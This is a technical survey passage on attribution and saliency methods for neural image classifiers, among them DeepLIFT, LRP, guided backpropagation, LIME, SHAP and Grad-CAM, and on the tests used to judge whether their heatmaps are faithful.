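*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduced DeepLIFT, which compares the network's run on the actual input with its run on a reference input. For a nonlinear unit with input z and output y, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with a multiplier, Δy/Δz, where Δ is the difference between the two runs. This is the slope of the line joining the unit's (z, y) points from the two runs. DeepLIFT then combines the multipliers by the chain rule in one backward pass, as backpropagation does with derivatives.

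In the saturation example, the ReLU's input 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the overall multiplier is also ½ and the score is 2 · ½ = 1. DeepLIFT gets the same answer as integrated gradients here without running the network at dozens of points.

The multipliers can still miss an interaction. Suppose a network computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's output is zero at both the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so its multiplier is zero and the scores are (1, 0). A second version of DeepLIFT, the RevealCancel rule, treats the positive part of the ReLU's input, 1, separately from the negative part, −3. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and adding it second leaves the output at 0, so its average effect is ½. By the same calculation, the negative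 part's effect is −½, and the final scores are (½, ½).

RevealCancel may give a score to noise even when the noise doesn't activate a unit, so in an experiment with DNA sequences the researchers used it only for the fully connected layer. They also tested the methods on handwritten digits by erasing the pixels that each method identified as distinguishing one digit from another. RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was uncommon in that network.

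Because DeepLIFT works through the internal steps, it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a pair:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

The functions f and g both output 1 at (3, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for both functions, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Ancona and colleagues found a more practical limit of DeepLIFT in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Where these networks multiply two signals, its scores diverged from those of integrated gradients and were not meaningful.

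### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score as the output's relevance and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Each input of a unit gets a share in proportion to its contribution to the unit's weighted sum. If aᵢ is the value of the lower unit, wᵢⱼ the weight and zⱼ the upper unit's sum, including its bias, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

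The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. No derivative appears in the rule, yet in a ReLU network with ε = 0 the result is exactly gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof, which goes as follows. Suppose that Rⱼ = zⱼ · ∂S/∂zⱼ for every unit in some layer. This is true at the output, where the relevance is S and the derivative of S with respect to itself is 1. Putting it into the rule cancels zⱼ and leaves

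Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂S/∂zⱼ = aᵢ · ∂S/∂aᵢ.

The value aᵢ is the output of a ReLU. If the ReLU is on, aᵢ = zᵢ and the gradient passes through unchanged, so Rᵢ = zᵢ · ∂S/∂zᵢ. If it is off, both sides are zero. The relation therefore also holds one layer further down, and repeating the step gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ at the input. The argument fails with sigmoid units, because LRP in effect uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input, which is not the sigmoid's slope.

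So the basic rule also fails in the saturation example, where it assigns the whole score to the bias and nothing to x. Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as taking large steps that avoid flat regions, but this rule doesn't do so in a ReLU network. They also report that LRP gives different scores to f and g, but that depends on whether the rule includes the bias in the denominator. With the bias, both networks get (3, −1), and without it they get (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) classify both basic LRP and gradient × input as first-order Taylor approximations.

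A larger ε changes the result. When ε = 0.1, a unit with a sum of 10 loses about 1% of its relevance, and a unit with a sum of 0.1 loses half. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 and reports a smoother version of gradient × input.

Other LRP rules depart further from the gradient. The αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then multiplies the first group's shares by α and the second group's by −β, where α − β = 1. For a ReLU with contributions of 6 and −4, whose output and relevance are both 2, the basic rule gives scores of 6 and −4. The αβ rule gives 2 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0, and 4 and −2 with α = 2 and β = 1. Each pair adds up to 2, but none matches both effects of removing the contributions one at a time. Removing the first would lower the ReLU's output by 2, and removing the second would raise it by 4.

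### Relevance propagation in transformers

The sharing rules don't work unchanged for two steps in transformers. In attention, a softmax computes how much weight each token gives to the others, and these weights depend on the input. Layer normalisation rescales each token's numbers using their mean and variance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes how adapted versions of LRP handle these two steps. Conservative propagation and DAVE treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants, and pass relevance back only through the values that attention adds together. AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax and the calculation that produces the attention weights.

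Holding the attention weights constant leaves out how one token affects the attention paid to another. Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 0 and each receives a weight of ½, so the output is 5. The constant-weight rule attributes all 5 to the first token and none to the second, even though removing the second token would raise the first token's weight to 1 and the output to 10.

*Playing the Network Backward* also proposes a common description of gradients and the αβ rule, as a game in which two players move from the network's output back towards its input. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the other player, and at each ReLU the player whose turn it is may stop. If both play optimally, they stop at every ReLU that is off. The gradient for an input is then the sum of weighted visits to it on one player's turns minus the sum on the other's. A second version of the game, in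 which players spread their moves over several routes instead of always taking the best, gives the αβ rule. The results are exact for ReLU networks. For transformers, they are exact only when the attention pattern and certain other internal quantities are held constant, so the game still relies on these simplifications.

The game does suggest new settings, such as how strongly the players favour the best routes. One setting, chosen to make heatmaps match the outlines of objects, scored 0.711 on that measure, compared with 0.644 for the best earlier method, on 565 test images with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. However, the same setting did worse than AttnLRP in a test that changes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class score falls (7.48 against 6.43, where lower is better). The paper acknowledges that concentrating the heatmap on the object can remove evidence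 outside it that the network used.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal back only if the ReLU is on, and the older DeconvNet method does so only if the signal is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both, so it loses negative effects. In the network f above, raising x₂ can lower the output, but the signal that reaches max(0, x₂) is always negative, so x₂ always gets a score of zero.

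Guided backpropagation maps are much sharper than gradient maps. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that this is because the method partly reconstructs the image. They prove that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained.

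To see why, consider one patch of the image. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to the patch all point partly in its direction, so their average resembles the patch. An ordinary gradient adds these filters with weights from the next layer, which are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the filters no longer cancel and their sum reproduces the patch. Small filters help because a patch with few pixels takes few filters to reconstruct. In experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better reconstruction than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

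The argument is less strict for a trained network, because its weights are not random. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that units in the first fully connected layer have similarly distributed incoming weights, so each would produce nearly the same map. The choice of class changes only how these maps are added up. The reconstruction is partial because the convolutional layers still filter out some patches, such as those without edges. Experiments support this account. Across 10,000 images, switching to another class changed gradient maps far more than guided backpropagation maps. When a tiny alteration made the network classify a panda as a busby, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

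*When Explanations Lie* (2019) studies the same problem more generally and traces it to convergence. If a rule passes back only positive shares, as the αβ rule does with β = 0, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices tends to make different starting signals proportional. For example, suppose each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Four layers turn a signal of (1, 0) for one class into (41, 40), and a signal of (0, 1) for another into (40, 41). The later layers then affect the overall strength of the map but barely change its pattern. The paper finds that this can happen only when a method modifies backpropagation, so plain gradients and methods that treat the network as a black box are not affected.

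The maps can still be useful despite these results. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that such methods have helped researchers find spurious correlations, and objects that the theories explain known behaviour without predicting anything new. It interprets the maps as showing which input information the network used, not how much each input contributed to the class score.

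### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It covers random combinations of an image's parts, runs the network on each altered image, and fits a linear model to the results. If zᵢ is 1 when part i is visible and 0 when it is covered, LIME chooses the weights wᵢ and a constant b to minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (F(z) − b − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²,

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of parts small. The function π gives more weight to images close to the original. The weights wᵢ are the explanation.

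The linear model's weights depend on how far the samples are from the original image. Suppose a class score is 1 if a wheel is visible in either of two patches, and 0 if both are covered. If the samples cover at most one patch at a time, the score never changes, and the best fit gives both patches a weight of zero. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the best fit gives each patch a weight of ½, with a constant of ¼, and its prediction is wrong by ¼ in every case. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise object that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to leave the flat part of the function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that images with covered parts may be implausible, and that the choice of samples can make the attribution scores unstable.

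SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the parts in the set S are present. With n parts, the score of part i is its average effect over all the subsets of the others:

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)].

SHAP adds the parts in every possible order and gives each part a weight equal to the average change in the score when it is added. In the wheel example, whichever patch comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the weights are also ½ and ½, where integrated gradients gave (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results. SHAP makes no linear approximation to the network's response, but averaging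 loses information, since each patch would also get ½ if the score rose to 1 only when both wheels were present.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 parts, so a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network, and many of the partly erased images will not resemble anything in the training data. In practice, researchers group the pixels and estimate the scores from samples. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the Shapley values are the solution. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP used 80 groups of pixels and took 6.7 seconds per image, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the αβ rule. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as an efficient approximation to Shapley values, but its accuracy depends on the version. For min(x₁,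 x₂) at (1, 3), the RevealCancel rule gives (½, ½), the same as SHAP, while the basic multipliers give (1, 0).

### Nonlinear saliency maps

Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, recompute the gradient as they change the image. At each step they blur the pixels with small gradients and shift the others in the direction that raises the chosen class's score. They blur pixels rather than mask them because masking adds content of its own. When they masked more than about 20% of an image, the networks invariably classified it as something like a puzzle piece.

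One of their photographs shows two dogs, and the network gave it a probability of 99.98% for English springer and 0.01% for border collie. The ordinary gradient map marked both dogs for both classes. The nonlinear map marked the dog in front for the springer and the one behind for the collie. For a picture of a hummingbird on a feeder, the network's second most likely class was "whistle". The ordinary map marked both the bird and the feeder for that class, while the nonlinear map marked only the feeder. Grad-CAM did about as well as the nonlinear map on this picture.

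Rosenzweig and colleagues write that their maps "fully account for the nonlinearity" of the network. That claim is too strong, because each step still uses a linear approximation. By the end, the image has also changed so much that a class's probability can rise from 0.01% to over 95%, so the map describes the changes that lead to a different image. The procedure may not converge, since later steps cannot undo the blurring, so they choose the best image along the way. They show results for eight pictures. As a check, they blurred the pixels marked for each picture's top two classes, which lowered the class's probability in 14 of the 16 cases.

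### Common axioms and what remains

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine what attribution methods have in common if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, sensitivity and linearity. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the function. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline both satisfy all three axioms.

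For a smooth function f, take the Taylor expansion around any point x₀ and write R for everything beyond the linear terms. By linearity, the attribution φ splits into the scores for the linear part and the scores for R. Completeness and sensitivity fully determine the first set, so

φᵢ(x, f) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + φᵢ(x, R).

The first term is gradient × input when x₀ = x and the baseline is zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the overall size of the second term is at most ½LdM, where d is the number of inputs, M is the largest curvature of f, and L measures how strongly the scores respond to a change in the function. They conclude that methods obeying the axioms can produce attributions similar to gradient × input.

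That holds for a nearly linear function, but the remainder can also be most of the attribution. In the saturation example, with the kink slightly rounded so that f is smooth, expanding at x = 2 gives a first term of 0 and a remainder of 1, while expanding at x = 0 gives a first term of 2 and a remainder of −1. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and SHAP have the same first term, so they differ only in the remainder. The bound is also loose for images because it grows with d, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by rounding the kinks less and less, but this makes the curvature at a kink, and therefore the bound, grow without limit.

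Integrated gradients doesn't satisfy the condition on L. For example, the function 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 10 and x₂ a score of −10.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by keeping linearity and giving up the other two axioms. In their framework, an input's score is a weighted average of the function's outputs over the whole input space, and the weights define the method. One method holds the input at its actual value and averages over all values of the others. For ReLU networks, they derive an exact formula for the score, a weighted sum of the outputs at the centres of the regions where the network is linear. Without the sensitivity axiom, however, an input can get a nonzero score even if the network ignores it. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with both inputs between 0 and 1, holding x₂ fixed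 and averaging over x₁ always gives x₂ a score of ½.

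## How wrong are heatmaps when the right answer is known?

We can measure a heatmap's error only if we know what the network used, and nobody knows that for an ordinary network. Researchers therefore build cases where at least part of the answer is certain, for example by cutting a network's connections to one region of the image or training it to rely on a cue they planted. Most of these tests date from 2016 to 2022 and use convolutional networks, so their results may not hold for vision transformers.

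### A network with no access to the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide the clearest test, the modified VGG-16 whose classifier part has no access to the lower rows of cells. Their theorem about a smaller, untrained network, whose linear layer ignores the lower half of the grid, also puts a minimum on the false highlight. If the network has V filters, with V greater than 20, and its random weights have mean zero and variance τ², the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell is at least

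(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖.

Here h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the image patch that the cell's filters cover. The bound depends on how bright this patch is, but not on whether the linear layer uses the cell.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying an untrained network by citing research in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training. This happens only under certain conditions, which a practical classifier may not meet. The bound also applies to the values before Grad-CAM rescales them, so it doesn't determine how bright the unused half will look.

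Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend using a single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. However, a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, which gives every cell the same weight. No choice of weights could make the network ignore only the lower half of its last feature maps, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary ResNet.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained the masked VGG-16 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network, which cannot use the bottom 24% of the image, ranked the correct class first for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The drop is small, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

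They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image contains two animals of the same class, one in the upper part and one in the strip the network cannot use. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These pictures have a visible seam, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they asked the image generator DALL·E 3 for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit.

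For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the part in the unusable strip by the norm of the whole map, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The correct result is 0%. The averages were:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
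| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

A uniform heatmap, which carries no information, would have an error of 49%, because the strip is 24% of the image and √0.24 is about 0.49. Grad-CAM's error is less than half that, but far from zero. Eigen-CAM does slightly worse than the uniform map, which is unsurprising for a method that ignores the class score. Opti-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM even though it optimises the network's actual response, by searching for the map weights that best preserve the class score when the heatmap is used as a mask.

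Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM derive their weights from runs of the network instead of gradients, yet they do only slightly better than Grad-CAM. The main fault is therefore probably the use of a single weight for a whole feature map, rather than the linear approximation of the classifier part. A filter that detects fur on the upper animal also responds to fur on the lower one, and all of these methods multiply both responses by the same number.

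The test images are designed to provoke this error, so the shares may be lower for ordinary photographs. But the measure is lenient, because it counts only the values over the bottom 24% of the image. The mask disconnects 64% of the cells, and any value that a method gives to one of them is wrong.

HiResCAM was certain to score 0%, because it always gives disconnected cells a value of zero. The score doesn't show how accurate HiResCAM is in the upper five rows, where three fully connected layers follow and it has no guarantee. The measure also ignores evidence that a map misses, such as the usable pixels within the 61% of the image that HiResCAM's enlarged map leaves blank. A method that always left the lower half blank would also score 0%, whatever network it was explaining.

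Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau presented the same theorem and figures at the IJCAI conference in 2025, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, so the evidence still comes from one trained network and 200 images.

### Exact contributions on PASCAL VOC

In the masked network, the right answer is certain only for the cells that cannot affect the output, but Draelos and Carin used networks for which it is certain for every cell. They trained their variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which end in one fully connected layer without pooling, on 7,087 images from PASCAL VOC 2012 and an extension of it. PASCAL VOC is a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes of objects, and its validation set of 1,449 images includes outlines of the objects.

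Draelos and Carin treat the cells' exact terms in the class score as the correct values and measure each heatmap's distance from them as the square root of the summed squared differences. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's average distance was 0 for every class on both networks.

HiResCAM's error is zero by definition, because its formula computes exactly the terms that Draelos and Carin define as the truth. Their definition is reasonable, but it assumes that a cell's contribution is the effect of setting its feature maps to zero. If the contribution were instead the effect of replacing them with their averages over many images, the truth would be Σₖ wₖ(p)(Aₖ(p) − Āₖ(p)), where Āₖ(p) is that average, and HiResCAM would have an error too.

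Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging the gradients makes a difference on real photographs, but it is harder to judge how serious that difference is. A distance of 3 could come from nine places that are fully bright in one map and blank in the other, or from hundreds of discrepancies too slight to notice.

Draelos and Carin also measured how well the heatmaps covered the objects. They kept the part of each heatmap above a threshold, which they chose for each method, class and network to give the best result. They then divided the area shared by this part and the object by the total area covered by either. The average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Grad-CAM's heatmaps therefore fitted the objects slightly better, although they were less accurate. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging the gradients spreads the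 highlight from the places the network used to the rest of the object.

Like Mucsányi and colleagues, Draelos and Carin reject overlap with an object as a measure of whether a heatmap is correct, because the network may have used the background. They propose using overlap to assess the network instead, once the heatmap is proven to be exact. They therefore take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that their networks relied partly on backgrounds and accompanying objects. This is plausible, but overlap would also be lower if the heatmap's grid were coarse or the network needed only part of an object.

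To find out how people perceive Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs from the ResNet to 42 online workers. Five workers compared each pair, choosing which map had the bigger highlight, which had the smoother or rounder highlight, and which was more focused on the named object. They could also answer that there was no difference. This produced 3,750 judgements. For dogs, 71% of the answers named Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger and 14% named HiResCAM's. In 18 of the 20 classes, workers chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the object more often than HiResCAM's. For sofas, 80% of the answers named Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 13% named HiResCAM's.

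Someone who expects a good explanation to mark the object would usually pick the map that matches the network's calculation less closely, though the workers didn't say which map they would trust. This is the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, measured here on networks whose faithful map is known.

Draelos and Carin show the same error on chest CT scans for which a network predicted two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, which could mislead a doctor into thinking the network had based its predictions on the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

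### Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2016, they tested its faithfulness by computing the rank correlation between its heatmaps and occlusion maps, which show how much the class score changes when a patch of the image is covered. A correlation of 1 means both maps put the parts of the image in the same order of importance, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

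Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM's correlation with the measured effect of covering each patch was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than all existing methods. These results support this for the methods they tested, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and patches that rank high in a Grad-CAM map often rank much lower by the effect of covering them.

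Errors in Grad-CAM may not explain all of the disagreement, because occlusion maps depend on the choice of patch and can miss evidence that appears in two places. But occlusion measures how the whole nonlinear network responds to a specific change, and Grad-CAM predicts that response poorly.

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, has the highest correlation in the comparison, 0.261. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it in a study of trust, in which they showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. They take this as evidence that the maps help people trust the better network.

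Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, so the workers may instead have preferred VGG-16 because its pictures looked sharper. Testing this requires a way to check whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for heatmaps that doesn't require knowing the correct one. They assume only that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it must change when that learning is destroyed.

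In their main procedure, they start with a trained network and replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then do the same to each layer below in turn until the whole network is random. At every stage they recompute the heatmap and compare it with the original. This takes 17 stages for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They measure similarity in several ways, including rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns of light and dark in corresponding patches of two images.

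Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. Because Guided Grad-CAM failed this test, its correlation with occlusion maps proves little, even though that correlation was the highest of the methods compared.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline, so the bird's shape can come from the image itself, and a person who looked only at the map's brightness would miss that the evidence for and against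 the class was scrambled.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on their training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new images. A heatmap from such a network shouldn't look like an explanation of why an image shows a 0, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Compared with maps from networks trained on the correct labels, gradient maps changed substantially and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected.

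Adebayo and colleagues find that the failing maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. They use a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over positions to show why even ordinary gradients can outline edges. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the gradient can change there too.

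Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. When Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's smooth, coarse maps tend to look alike, but whether Grad-CAM passes still depends on the similarity measure used.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate. Grad-CAM's weights depend on the network, so its maps can change when the network changes and still be wrong. In the masked VGG-16, they highlighted a region that had no connection to the score.

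### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that heatmap methods rank in roughly opposite orders on the randomisation test and on an occlusion test. For the occlusion test, they ranked the parts of an image by heatmap score, replaced patches with a blurred copy of the image, and tracked the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better on this test than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

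One reason is that the test rewards noise. For two corresponding patches A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the patches are identical, the covariance is also 1 and the factor is 1. If they are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, which would help them to pass whether or not they explain anything.

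Their second objection is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers working as before. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, neither does g(φ(x)), whatever g is, so a correct heatmap should leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass remained irrelevant in the LRP maps. A method can make its maps change more than this only by becoming less accurate.

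Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, are affected even less. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay similar, but it would score worse on the test for doing so.

These objections make the test less reliable for ranking methods. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, with no lower layers left intact. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good method should be sensitive to the network's weights, but they argue that a method can fail the test for other reasons.

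Maps from trained and random networks may look alike because the picture contains only one thing to highlight, such as a single digit on a black background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses pictures that contain more than one object, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise a shape, so it is known which object determines the label. Maps from both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation marked the right object and looked different from those of a random network. On tasks like these, this comparison gives no reason to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation can evidently find the relevant object in some trained networks, although it retains little information about the class in others.

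### Networks trained on planted cues

People often use heatmaps to check whether a network relies on something irrelevant. Draelos and Carin mention a network that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens in the X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such a cue themselves and tested whether explanations revealed it.

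The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The training images of one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur added to the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image of a child before puberty had a tag, so a network could identify that age group from the tag instead of the bones.

To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. For comparison, they trained normal networks, in which fewer than 10% of predictions switched for any of the cues. They then applied four attribution methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They didn't test Grad-CAM, so the study provides no direct evidence about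 it.

When the cue was a tag or stripes and the experimenters knew what to look for, the heatmaps could show that the network relied on it. They were less effective when the cue was a blurred background. Heatmaps from a normal network could also wrongly suggest that it relied on a tag that had no influence. Someone who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs a further check, such as removing the tag and running the network again.

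The methods did worst when the user didn't know the cue. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images without any cue, and found that the maps did not reliably show which network was defective. This seriously limits the methods in practice, but the heatmaps aren't necessarily wrong. If a photograph contains no tag, the defective network may classify it from the same features as a normal network would, and a perfectly faithful heatmap would then look normal too. Each heatmap explains only one image, so it can't reveal a fault that appears only in other images.

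Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw only the predictions or one of two other kinds of explanation. The experimenters warned one of two groups about possible false cues. Without a warning, no explanation helped participants detect the defective networks. Among those who were warned, SmoothGrad still didn't help. The only explanation that did was a method that measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines in advance, and it helped only when the cues were visible.

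These results fit the doctor and nurse example, in which Selvaraju and colleagues found a gender bias using Grad-CAM. Their pictures contained the cue, a face or a hairstyle, which anyone could recognise as suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, by computing them for images that contain the cue and for the class it is thought to predict. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader negative conclusion. It proposes another way to compare different kinds of explanations and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues.

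### Chest X-rays and radiologists

In medicine, researchers often compare heatmaps with what a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, but the figures below come from the preprint of July that year.

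Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the X-rays, and the study treated their outlines as correct. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The heatmaps came from ensembles of 30 networks. Saporta and colleagues measured how much the outlines overlapped. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often a heatmap's brightest point, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the correct outline. They counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so its misclassifications don't explain the results.

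Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but it did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% worse (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%). The results varied widely by finding. Its overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred several times on one X-ray.

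The most striking case is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network scored 0.969 at detecting them, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the device only 35.7% of the time.

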